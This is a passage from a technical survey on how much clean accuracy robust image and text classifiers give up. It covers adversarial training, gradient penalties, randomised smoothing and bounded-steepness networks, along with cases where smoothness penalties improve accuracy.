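A soft penalty on the slope of the logits should have the same effect, but milder, since it also discourages large logits. *LiST* (2026) proposes choosing the slope limit by calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. It proves that, under some regularity conditions, a network trained with a certain limit needs no temperature adjustment afterwards. Calibration is a different goal from accuracy, so this limit may not be the one that loses the least accuracy.

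### What happens at larger scale

If data and capacity are the bottlenecks, increasing both should raise clean and robust accuracy together. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in the most detail in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million CIFAR-10-style images made by image generators. The radius was always 8/255, and the training loss was TRADES with a penalty weight of 5.

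Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, raised both accuracies, reaching 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust, compared with 89.7% and 63.1% for the robust self-training with TRADES described above. The newer robust accuracy was also measured against a stronger set of attacks. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 93.3% and 71.7%, so the gains did not depend on mixing in real photographs.

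Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at about 100%, which implies an accuracy cost of about six points. Measuring the cost exactly would require a network with the same architecture, trained normally on the same images.

They fitted the test loss with a formula that separates the contributions of capacity and data. For N parameters and D images of perfect quality, it is

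loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

The A term approaches zero as the network grows and the B term as the dataset grows, while E remains at any scale. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when N and D increase at roughly the same rate, which supports both explanations. But at 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the compute used for their best network, the formula predicts a loss of 0.53, of which E accounts for 0.48. The formula predicts the combined TRADES loss and does not give a separate prediction for clean accuracy.

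The fit, converted to accuracy under attack, levels off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or created a convincing object of another class. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

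Preliminary results from the same team indicate that attacks during training create invalid images too. The network would then learn from images whose labels no longer fit, which could reduce clean accuracy as well. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an altered image always keeps its correct label, which may partly explain why their remedy works better at 2/255 than at 8/255. More data and larger networks would not remove any accuracy loss caused by invalid images.

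More recent scaling studies cover other models but report less about clean accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models and finds that the attack success rate is 13.4 percentage points lower with ten times as many parameters, but only about 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data. The attacks include random changes, masks and image corruptions, so these rates do not measure robustness to the worst change within a radius.

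*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the compute needed to make text classifiers robust, using Pythia language models of several sizes. Adversarial training must reduce the success rate of GCG, an automated search for text that changes a model's answer, to 10% or less. Accuracy on unattacked text must stay within two points of its starting value. Larger models need fewer adversarial examples, but each round of training takes more compute. Because the criterion caps the accuracy loss at two points, the study doesn't measure how that loss varies with model size.

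*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation when a model answers, rather than during training, can raise accuracy on clean inputs without improving resistance to attacks. The models took both images and text, and most were small. The extra computation did help against attacks when earlier training had enabled the model to follow security instructions on attacked inputs.

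## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers give up?

The best CIFAR-10 network by Bartoldson and colleagues loses about six percentage points of clean accuracy, and most robust image classifiers lose more. Across published models, the average loss ranges from 3.5 to 29.5 points, depending on the dataset, the attack and the reference model.

Papers on robust training seldom report an ordinary network's clean accuracy alongside the robust network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore collects reference accuracies for all 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench* (2021). They measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and invite outsiders to try stronger ones.

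Bunzel covers four settings. In three, the attack may change every colour value in the image by up to ε (an ℓ∞ radius), on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5 (an ℓ2 radius). An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR image can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the ℓ2 attack is generally weaker. The accuracy losses below are averages in percentage points.

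| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust models | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 87.5% | 91.8% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Mean robust accuracy | 53.4% | 76.4% | 32.1% | 46.7% |
| Cost against the best ordinary model | 12.0 | 7.7 | 29.5 | 17.9 |
| Cost against the median ordinary model | 11.4 | 7.1 | 24.3 | 9.5 |
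| Cost against the same or a related architecture | 7.6 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 8.5 |
| Cost against exact architecture matches only | 7.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Ten most robust models, against the best ordinary model | 5.9 | 5.7 | 21.2 | 13.1 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust models are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which is the relevant comparison for someone choosing a model to deploy. The loss is 7.9 points against ordinary models with exactly the same architecture, which is closer to the effect of robust training itself. Losses are largest on CIFAR-100. It has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 spread over ten times as many classes, which probably contributes.

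These averages mix old models with newer ones. Robust ImageNet models from 2020 averaged 60.3% clean accuracy, 30 points below the best ordinary model of the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, 13.7 points below the best ordinary model by then. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same gap shrank from 14.9 points to 8.1. As of April 2026, the newest models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists dated from 2024, so Bunzel's figures don't cover anything more recent.

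### How reliable are the gaps?

The best ordinary models differ from the robust ones in much more than robust training. The 91.0% reference accuracy on ImageNet comes from CoCa, a foundation model trained on images and text. The maximum stays at 91.0% when Bunzel filters out models that used extra data, which suggests that the filter misses some, and Bunzel acknowledges that the label it relies on is imperfect.

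The reference accuracies for each architecture have problems too, because they come from papers and code collections with different training recipes. For WideResNet-28-10, a popular 28-layer network, Bunzel uses 96.0%, but the ordinary version on RobustBench reaches only 94.8%. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-10 list has 92.2% clean accuracy, so it gives up 3.8 points by the first reference and 2.6 by the second. It was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. An ordinary network trained on the same images might be more accurate than either reference, so both figures may be too low.

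Of the 184 architecture references, 94 are for a related architecture rather than the robust model's own. Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16, one of the largest networks on the list, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The smaller network's accuracy is 95.3%, lower than the 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, so the accuracy drops calculated for the largest networks are probably too small. The smallest drop on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.1 points, is for a system that combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary ResNet-152 but is compared with WideResNet-40-8 alone. In the ℓ2 setting, one robust model appears 0.4 points more accurate than its reference, but every model compared with its own architecture loses at least 0.8 points.

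Exact matches avoid this problem but cover only 41 of 98 models on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 10 of 38 on CIFAR-100. The smaller accuracy loss for exact matches on CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect which models they include. On ImageNet, all 30 models count as exact matches, although some have a modified first stage.

Some models on the list are hardly robust. Among the exact CIFAR-10 matches at 8/255, the smallest accuracy drop is 2.2 points, for a ResNet-18 with 1.35% robust accuracy. At the other extreme, a five-layer network from 2020 has a clean accuracy of 44.7% and guaranteed robustness on 32.2% of images. Leaving it out would lower the mean accuracy drop against the best ordinary model by 0.4 points.

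Bunzel also ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts a network called MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10 with 75.3% robust accuracy. A stronger attack has since cut that to 73.1%, and the network by Bartoldson and colleagues now leads with 73.7%. Both networks have a clean accuracy of about 93.6%, so the correction barely changes how much accuracy the leading model gives up.

Several of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but their mean in the tables is 87.5%. Another gives an ImageNet reference accuracy of 93.6%, which is higher than that of the best ordinary model in the tables. The tables look sound, because averaging the clean accuracies on RobustBench gives the same means Bunzel reports, 87.5% for CIFAR-10 and 66.6% for CIFAR-100.

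The strongest recent robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 seem to give up roughly three to six percentage points of accuracy. The lower figure comes from comparing them with ordinary networks of the same architecture, and the higher figure comes from comparing them with the best ordinary model of any kind.

### Each further gain in robustness costs more

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the TRADES penalty and kept everything else fixed. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step attack. The last column shows the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained, compared with the previous row.

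| Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean points lost per robust point gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 2.2 |

The growing loss of clean accuracy matches the theory for weak penalties. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, by contrast, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

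The same team also trained an ordinary WideResNet-34-10, which reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10. On this architecture, TRADES lowered accuracy by 6.7 points at a weight of 1 and by 10.4 points at a weight of 6. Robust accuracy at the higher weight was 56.6% under the 20-step attack, but RobustBench later measured 53.1% with AutoAttack, which is stronger. The earlier figure therefore overstated the robustness gained for that loss of accuracy.

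Robust classifiers also lose more accuracy at a larger perturbation radius. In experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, the drop was 1.9 points at 2/255 and 7.9 points at 8/255, although they also used a smaller network at 2/255.

### Penalising the gradient directly

Adversarial training is slow because each step needs several extra passes through the network to find the change to the image that raises the loss most. At a small radius, adversarial training amounts to a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss, so applying that penalty directly to unaltered images should have a similar effect.

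Zhang and colleagues tested an early input-gradient penalty, from 2017, on WideResNet-34-10. Clean accuracy was 95.3%, the same as without the penalty, but robust accuracy against the attack they used was 0%.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, successfully applied the gradient penalty on ImageNet with Swin-B, a vision transformer. They started from a pretrained network and trained it for another 100 epochs (passes through the data), using either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

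| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points, and adversarial training lowers it by 7.0. At a radius of 4/255, the penalty's robust accuracy is 4.5 points lower than that of adversarial training. The two are almost level at 1/255, though adversarial training might have done better there if trained at that radius.

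A heavier penalty doesn't close the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised its weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight of the task loss from 0.8 to 0.6. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points to 52.5%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, and the resulting network was worse than the adversarially trained one on both measures. The penalty's advantage is that each training step takes 63% as long as in adversarial training.

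Much depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. The common ReLU function has a kink at zero, whereas GELU, which Swin uses, is smooth. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with each:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
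| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.3% | 32.6% |

A ReLU network's gradient jumps at the kinks, so gradient descent may fail to reduce a penalty on that gradient. Most of the ReLU network's loss of accuracy therefore came from failed optimisation rather than from smoothness itself. Even the smooth version needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

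An ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of about 76%, so the version with GELU loses around 16 points with either method, more than twice as much as Swin-B loses. The ResNets trained for only half as long, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

### Guaranteed robustness through noise

AutoAttack can miss a change that would have made the network misclassify the image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it counts a correct answer only if the answer is proven to stay the same under every change within the radius.

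One way to obtain such a proof, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with different Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies get that answer, it cannot change within a Euclidean radius of

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. In practice researchers estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

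The classifier must work on very noisy images, so more noise means lower accuracy. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, added a penalty that pulls the prediction for each noisy copy towards the average prediction over the copies. Their results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty:

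| Noise σ | Penalty weight | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0 | 76.6% | 42.2% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 75.9% | 57.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 47.2% | 34.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 47.1% | 38.1% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 20 | 43.8% | 36.0% | 28.4% |

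At σ = 0.25, the consistency penalty costs 0.7 points and raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 15.4 points. Compared with the roughly 95% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, however, the total cost is about 19 points, nearly all of it from the noise. (The zeros at radius 1 arise because 100,000 copies at this noise level cannot certify a radius above 0.95.)

A heavier penalty can lower clean accuracy by more than it raises certified accuracy. At σ = 0.5, doubling the weight from 10 to 20 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.8 points. Certified accuracy rises by 1.4 points at radius 1 but falls by 2.2 points at radius 0.5.

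On ImageNet, at σ = 0.5, a penalty weight of 10 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 57% to 54% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 37% to 41%. Jeong and Shin used only 500 test images here, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, argue that comparing methods at the same noise level is misleading, because each method trades accuracy for robustness differently. They adjust the noise until the methods have about the same clean accuracy, then compare the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. On CIFAR-10 they found:

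| Clean accuracy, approximately | Average radius, noise only | Average radius, with consistency penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74% | 0.455 | 0.545 |
| 65% | 0.508 | 0.707 |
| 60% | 0.527 | 0.734 |
| 56% | 0.521 | 0.761 |
| 46% | 0.492 | 0.762 |

With noise alone, adding enough to push clean accuracy below 60% also reduces the average guaranteed radius. With the penalty, the average radius stops growing at about 56% clean accuracy, and giving up another ten points doesn't increase it. The extra noise still helps someone who needs a large guaranteed radius on a few images.

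A classifier can use a different noise level for prediction than for training. Nandi and colleagues trained a classifier at σ = 1 and then used σ = 0.8 for its predictions. Clean accuracy rose from 45.9% to 47.0% and the average radius from 0.492 to 0.531, so some of the accuracy loss measured at σ = 1 was avoidable without retraining.

### Networks with bounded steepness

Networks with a slope limit, like those of Béthune and colleagues, need no noise, because the gap between the top score and the next one directly gives a certified radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build such a network from operations that preserve or shrink distances, such as rotations and shifts of the image features. Their network has up to two billion parameters, while earlier designs rarely had more than a few hundred million.

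On CIFAR-10, a robust network with 256 million parameters has 85.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. This radius is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, it changes each by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale. With synthetic training images and 512 million parameters, clean accuracy rises to 92.7% and certified accuracy to 81.7%. At this radius, the larger network gives up only about two points of clean accuracy relative to an ordinary network with 95%.

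Larger networks needed more training data to improve both clean and certified accuracy. Without synthetic images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With synthetic images, enlarging it from 256 to 512 million parameters improved both. This fits the earlier evidence that small datasets and small networks account for part of the accuracy loss.

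The losses on ImageNet are still large, and they grow quickly with the radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate two-billion-parameter networks for two radii:

| Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Multiplying the radius by seven lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Even the more accurate network scores 27 points below the ordinary Swin-B, but their architectures differ so much that bounded steepness may not explain the whole gap.

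In 2020, Jeong and Shin's noise-smoothed ResNet-50 did better at radius 1, with 54% clean and 41% certified accuracy. However, it needs 100,000 passes to certify each image, and its guarantee is probabilistic. A network with bounded steepness gives a certain guarantee in one pass. Larger networks of this kind may narrow the difference in accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

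## When does a smoothness penalty raise accuracy instead?

A model trained on limited data partly fits the noise in its labels. A smoothness penalty weakens the model's fit to both this noise and the real patterns, so it raises accuracy when fitting less noise helps more than losing some of the patterns hurts. For most of the robust image classifiers in the previous section, the harm was larger and accuracy fell.

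### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

Hoerl and Kennard proved the classical version of this result in 1970 for ridge regression, which is the isotropic smoothness penalty for a linear model. With finite data and noisy labels, some positive penalty weight always brings the coefficients closer to their true values, on average, than ordinary least squares does.

The running example shows why. Suppose we already know that the coefficient on the signal is 1, and training only has to estimate the coefficient on n, whose true value is ρ, from N examples. Least squares gets this coefficient right on average, but label noise scatters the estimates around ρ with variance σ²/N (if the average of n² in the sample is 1). A matched penalty divides the estimate by 1 + λ. The expected squared error on new data then exceeds σ² by

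ρ²λ²/(1 + λ)² + (σ²/N)/(1 + λ)².

The first term is the cost of the penalty with unlimited data. The second is the error from fitted noise. For small λ, the first term grows as λ²ρ² while the second falls by about 2λσ²/N, so a weak enough penalty always helps. The total is lowest at λ = σ²/(Nρ²). With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 2, this gives:

| Training examples | Excess error, no penalty | Best λ | Excess error at best λ | Penalty helps if λ is below |
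| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.400 | 4.4 | 0.073 | any value |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.44 | 0.028 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.044 | 0.0038 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.00040 | 0.0044 | 0.00040 | 0.0089 |

With ten examples, the best penalty removes more than four fifths of the excess error. With 10,000, it removes less than half a percent, and a weight of 0.01 is too large. The best λ also depends on ρ and σ, which nobody knows in advance. People therefore choose it on held-out data and may miss such a small gain.

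Removing the nuisance completely leaves an excess error of ρ² = 0.09, whatever the number of examples N. This error is lower than with no penalty when N is below σ²/ρ², about 44 here. A nuisance can therefore carry information about the label and still not be worth using, because there are too few examples to estimate its effect well.

### Nuisances that really are irrelevant

If ρ is zero, the first term disappears and no penalty on n is too strong. An infinite weight removes the whole error of σ²/N. For large N, this gain is much larger than the best penalty gives when ρ is not zero, because that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/N². Lam and Wang found that a method needs correct outside information to improve the leading term of the excess error, and knowing that a nuisance is irrelevant is information of this kind.

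Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculate the gain exactly for linear models. They consider a set of transformations, such as rotations or mirror images, that leave the correct answer unchanged. Any predictor is the sum of its average over all transformed versions of the input and a remainder that averages to zero. If the transformations also leave the distribution of inputs unchanged, these two parts are uncorrelated. The true function has no remainder, so deleting the predictor's remainder lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's mean square.

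For least squares with d independent Gaussian inputs, one output and N > d + 1 examples, the average gain is

σ²(d − m)/(N − d − 1),

where m is the number of independent linear functions that the transformations leave unchanged. Take a strip of 20 pixels whose label stays the same when the strip is mirrored. The 20 coefficients must then form ten equal pairs, so m is 10. With 50 examples and σ = 1, ordinary least squares has an excess error of 0.69, and enforcing the symmetry halves it to 0.34. With 1,000 examples the gain is only 0.01. It is never zero as long as the labels contain noise and the symmetry rules out at least one linear function. Earlier theory had given only upper bounds on the error, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds the symmetry unaided.

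Elesedy and Zaidi enforce the symmetry exactly, while a penalty only encourages it. Simard and colleagues introduced an early penalty of this kind, TangentProp, for handwritten digits in the early 1990s. It penalises the derivative of the classifier's output along the directions in which small shifts and rotations move the image, so it is a matched penalty for changes that the designer knows to be harmless. The rotations must be small because rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it a 9.

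### Gains in image classifiers

Miyato and colleagues tested their worst-case penalty on clean images in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). On MNIST with all 60,000 labels, it raised accuracy by 0.47 points, cutting the test error from 1.11% to 0.64%. On CIFAR-10 with 50,000 labels, it raised accuracy by 0.86 points, cutting the error from 6.67% to 5.81%. Penalising random changes of the same length gave about half the gain, with errors of 0.84% and 6.30%.

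With 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, the error on MNIST was 1.36%, barely higher than the 1.27% with 1,000 labels. The same network with a penalty on random changes had an error of 6.81%. The experiment compares only methods that use unlabelled data, so it does not show how much the penalty improves on an unpenalised network.

A demonstration with eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones suggests how the method works. Early in training, the decision boundary runs through clusters of points, where a small change to an input alters the prediction. The penalty is largest there and pushes the boundary into the gaps between clusters. This improves accuracy if points in the same cluster usually share a label, an assumption that depends on the data and not on smoothness.

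Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced a method, AdvProp, that uses attacked images to raise it. AdvProp trains on clean and attacked images together, with separate batch normalisation for each. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal activity using averages over a batch of images. After training, AdvProp discards the batch normalisation used for attacked images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the accuracy of a large network, EfficientNet-B8, from 84.8% to 85.5%.

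For the slightly smaller EfficientNet-B7, the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 4.8 to 7.0 points on three harder versions with corrupted, unusual or restyled images. However, AdvProp is not a pure test of smoothness, because the network that people use after training has a different normalisation from the one trained to classify attacked images. The objective therefore doesn't directly require the network in use to resist attacks, and the attacked images act more like additional training data.

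### Gains in language models

Fine-tuning adapts a large pretrained model to a task with relatively few labelled examples, so overfitting is common. *SMART* (2019) combines a worst-case smoothness penalty with an optimisation method that keeps each update close to the previous model. It improved the results of models such as BERT and RoBERTa on several language benchmarks. Comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning measures the combined effect of the penalty and the optimisation method, so the improvement cannot be attributed to smoothness alone.

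Jukić and Šnajder (2025) provide a more detailed comparison in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*. Text tokens are discrete and cannot change by a small amount, so their method, JacHess, penalises sensitivity to the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. It penalises the Jacobian and the second derivatives at every layer. One version applies the penalty to the training examples, while the other alternates fine-tuning with smoothing on 1,000 unlabelled examples.

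They tested it on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding, with at most 10,000 training examples for each of the larger tasks. The scores below are averages of accuracy, F1 and correlation measures over the tasks and five runs, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | No penalty | Jacobian penalty on logits | JacHess, training text | Extra pretraining, unlabelled text | JacHess, unlabelled text |
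| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| OPT-125M | 69.4 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 84.4 | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.8 | 85.2 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 89.5 |

With unlabelled text, JacHess gains 2.0 to 4.5 points over fine-tuning without a penalty, but some of this may come from seeing more text. A fairer comparison is with a model that also uses unlabelled text but has no smoothness penalty. The fourth column of scores shows such a model, which continues the original language-model training on text from the task. JacHess gains 0.6 to 2.0 points over it. Using the training text alone, JacHess gains 0.8 to 3.0 points over fine-tuning without a penalty.

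A plain Jacobian penalty on the logits shows no consistent benefit and lowers Llama-2-7B's score by 1.6 points. JacHess can also lower scores. Its best version puts the most weight on the layers that were smoothest before fine-tuning. Reversing these weights gave Llama-2-7B a score of 81.9, 4.9 points below its score with no penalty. Jukić and Šnajder compared such settings on the development sets they also used for the main results, so choosing the best setting may have inflated the gains somewhat.

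### A ten-point gain with little help from the penalty

Rajput found the largest gain, in a small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 in the same four ways as the chest X-ray classifier. The second column gives results for a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, but has no figure for noisy copies without the consistency penalty.

| Training | Vision transformer | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
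| Task loss only | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 79.7% | 94.0% |
| Task loss on clean and noisy copies | 80.3% | |
| The same, plus the consistency penalty | 80.5% | 93.4% |

Noisy copies and the consistency penalty together raise the transformer's accuracy by 10.1 points, but noisy copies alone raise it by 9.9. The remaining 0.2 points are too small to attribute to the penalty, since Rajput puts the variation between single runs at about three points. A re-run gave 80.5% without the penalty and 81.5% with it, a difference also well within this variation.

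Smoothness may still have contributed to the gain, since training on noisy copies is itself a smoothness penalty on the outputs. But training on noisy copies also computes the task loss on two versions of each image at every step instead of one, which could help a network that has not finished learning. Separating the two effects would require a control that uses two clean copies or trains for longer.

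The reference models were also weak. CIFAR-10 networks usually reach about 95% accuracy, but the ResNet-18 reached only 87.2%, and even its best penalised version only approached the usual level. Virtual adversarial training gained 6.8 points over this ResNet-18 and 9.3 over the transformer, but only 0.9 in the experiments by Miyato and colleagues, where the reference already used dropout and reached 93.3%. Much of a penalty's apparent benefit can therefore come from correcting for poor training, which other methods would also have done.

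### Two mixed results from 2026

In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) tried a consistency penalty called R-Drop on a model that finds names, addresses and other personal details in text. R-Drop runs each training example through the network twice, with dropout switching off different random units each time, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. It therefore penalises sensitivity to noise inside the network rather than to changes in the input.

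Adding R-Drop to one intermediate training recipe raised F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, by 0.6 points on test text in seven languages. Adding it to a later recipe at the same weight lowered F1 by 0.5 points on 1,267 documents in twenty languages, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to −0.2. The test sets and the way of averaging over them also differed, so the recipe alone may not explain why the gain became a loss.

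Gains of this size can also arise by chance when researchers pick the best of several results. In the same project, the best of seven alternative designs for the model's output layer appeared to gain 1.6 points, but lost 0.3 when Graehl repeated the comparison.

Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tested a consistency penalty on a classifier that sorts requests to a digital assistant into eight intents. Training used only eight labelled examples per intent, so the theory above suggests a large benefit. The penalty compared each request with three altered versions, made by swapping, deleting or repeating words. With the penalty, mean accuracy over five runs fell by 0.64 points, from 91.6% to 90.9%. This is less than the standard error of the difference, which is about one point if the runs are independent.

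The penalty did not make the predictions more consistent. The share of requests with the same intent that received the same answer fell from 89.4% to 89.0%. Basu attributes this to the classifier's ordinary training, which already pulls examples of the same intent together and leaves the penalty little to add. Deleting a word can also change what a request means, and the penalty then pushes the classifier to treat two different requests as the same.

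A second benchmark, with 20 intents, also showed no gain: accuracy was 21.6% before and 21.7% after. This comparison is weak evidence, because something else was probably limiting both versions. The same kind of classifier reached 55.3% on this benchmark in the main experiments.

### What separates gains from losses

In the running example, the same penalty can reduce error in one recipe and increase it in another. With 100 examples, ρ = 0.3 and σ = 2, the best weight is 0.44, which lowers the excess error from 0.040 to 0.028. If the recipe already includes a regulariser of that strength, adding an identical one raises the excess error from 0.028 to 0.031, but a comparison with an unregularised model would still show an improvement of 0.009.

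Modern training recipes usually contain several regularisers, such as dropout, weight decay, data augmentation and early stopping. To raise accuracy, a smoothness penalty has to remove fitted noise that these leave behind. Whether it does depends on the recipe, so a gain over a model trained without them is weak evidence that the penalty will help a well-tuned one.

A smoothness penalty doesn't always raise accuracy when data is scarce, either. In the linear example by Raghunathan and colleagues, adding one altered, correctly labelled input to the training data raised the error. To help, the penalty has to act where the model's estimates are unreliable and leave alone the input directions that the answer depends on. This can fail badly. In Rajput's work on locating people's joints in images, virtual adversarial training cut the share of correctly placed joints from 42.5% to 11.9%, although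 the same method had given large gains on CIFAR-10.

As the training set grows, the error from fitting noise shrinks, so a smoothness penalty has less of this error to remove. The error it adds by suppressing real information stays the same at a fixed λ. A penalty weight that raises accuracy in a small pilot study can therefore lower it when the same training recipe is used on the full dataset.

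## Which choices of penalty keep the cost small?

The accuracy lost to a penalty depends on the penalty's direction as well as its weight. In the running example with ρ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, a matched penalty and an isotropic one both shrink the nuisance coefficient from 0.3 to 0.273, so they reduce sensitivity to n equally. But the matched penalty raises the squared error by 0.0007, while the isotropic one raises it by 0.0090, about twelve times as much. The difference arises entirely because the isotropic penalty also shrinks the signal coefficient, from 1 to 0.909.

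The order reverses for a classifier that predicts only the sign of y. The isotropic penalty divides both coefficients by 1.1, so no prediction changes sign and accuracy stays at 85.8% with σ = 0.5. The matched penalty changes the ratio of the coefficients and lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. But the isotropic penalty doesn't help this classifier, since its decisions respond to the nuisance exactly as before. Accuracy can still fall if s and n have unequal variances, as in Kumano's Gaussian problem.

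### Covering every direction of change

Rajput's Matching Principle (May 2026) addresses cases where the designer's knowledge of the nuisance is wrong or incomplete. The penalty must cover every direction in which inputs will move at deployment, or some sensitivity will remain however large λ is.

The proof uses a linear model whose unpenalised coefficients form a vector v. Training picks the coefficients w that minimise

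½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w,

where the matrix Σ′ sets how heavily the penalty weighs each direction. The solution is w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v. As λ grows, this shrinks w to zero in every direction that Σ′ covers and leaves it untouched in the others. If a scanner changes both the brightness and the grain of an image and the penalty covers only brightness, the response to grain stays where it was. Testing the model on brightness changes would not reveal the problem.

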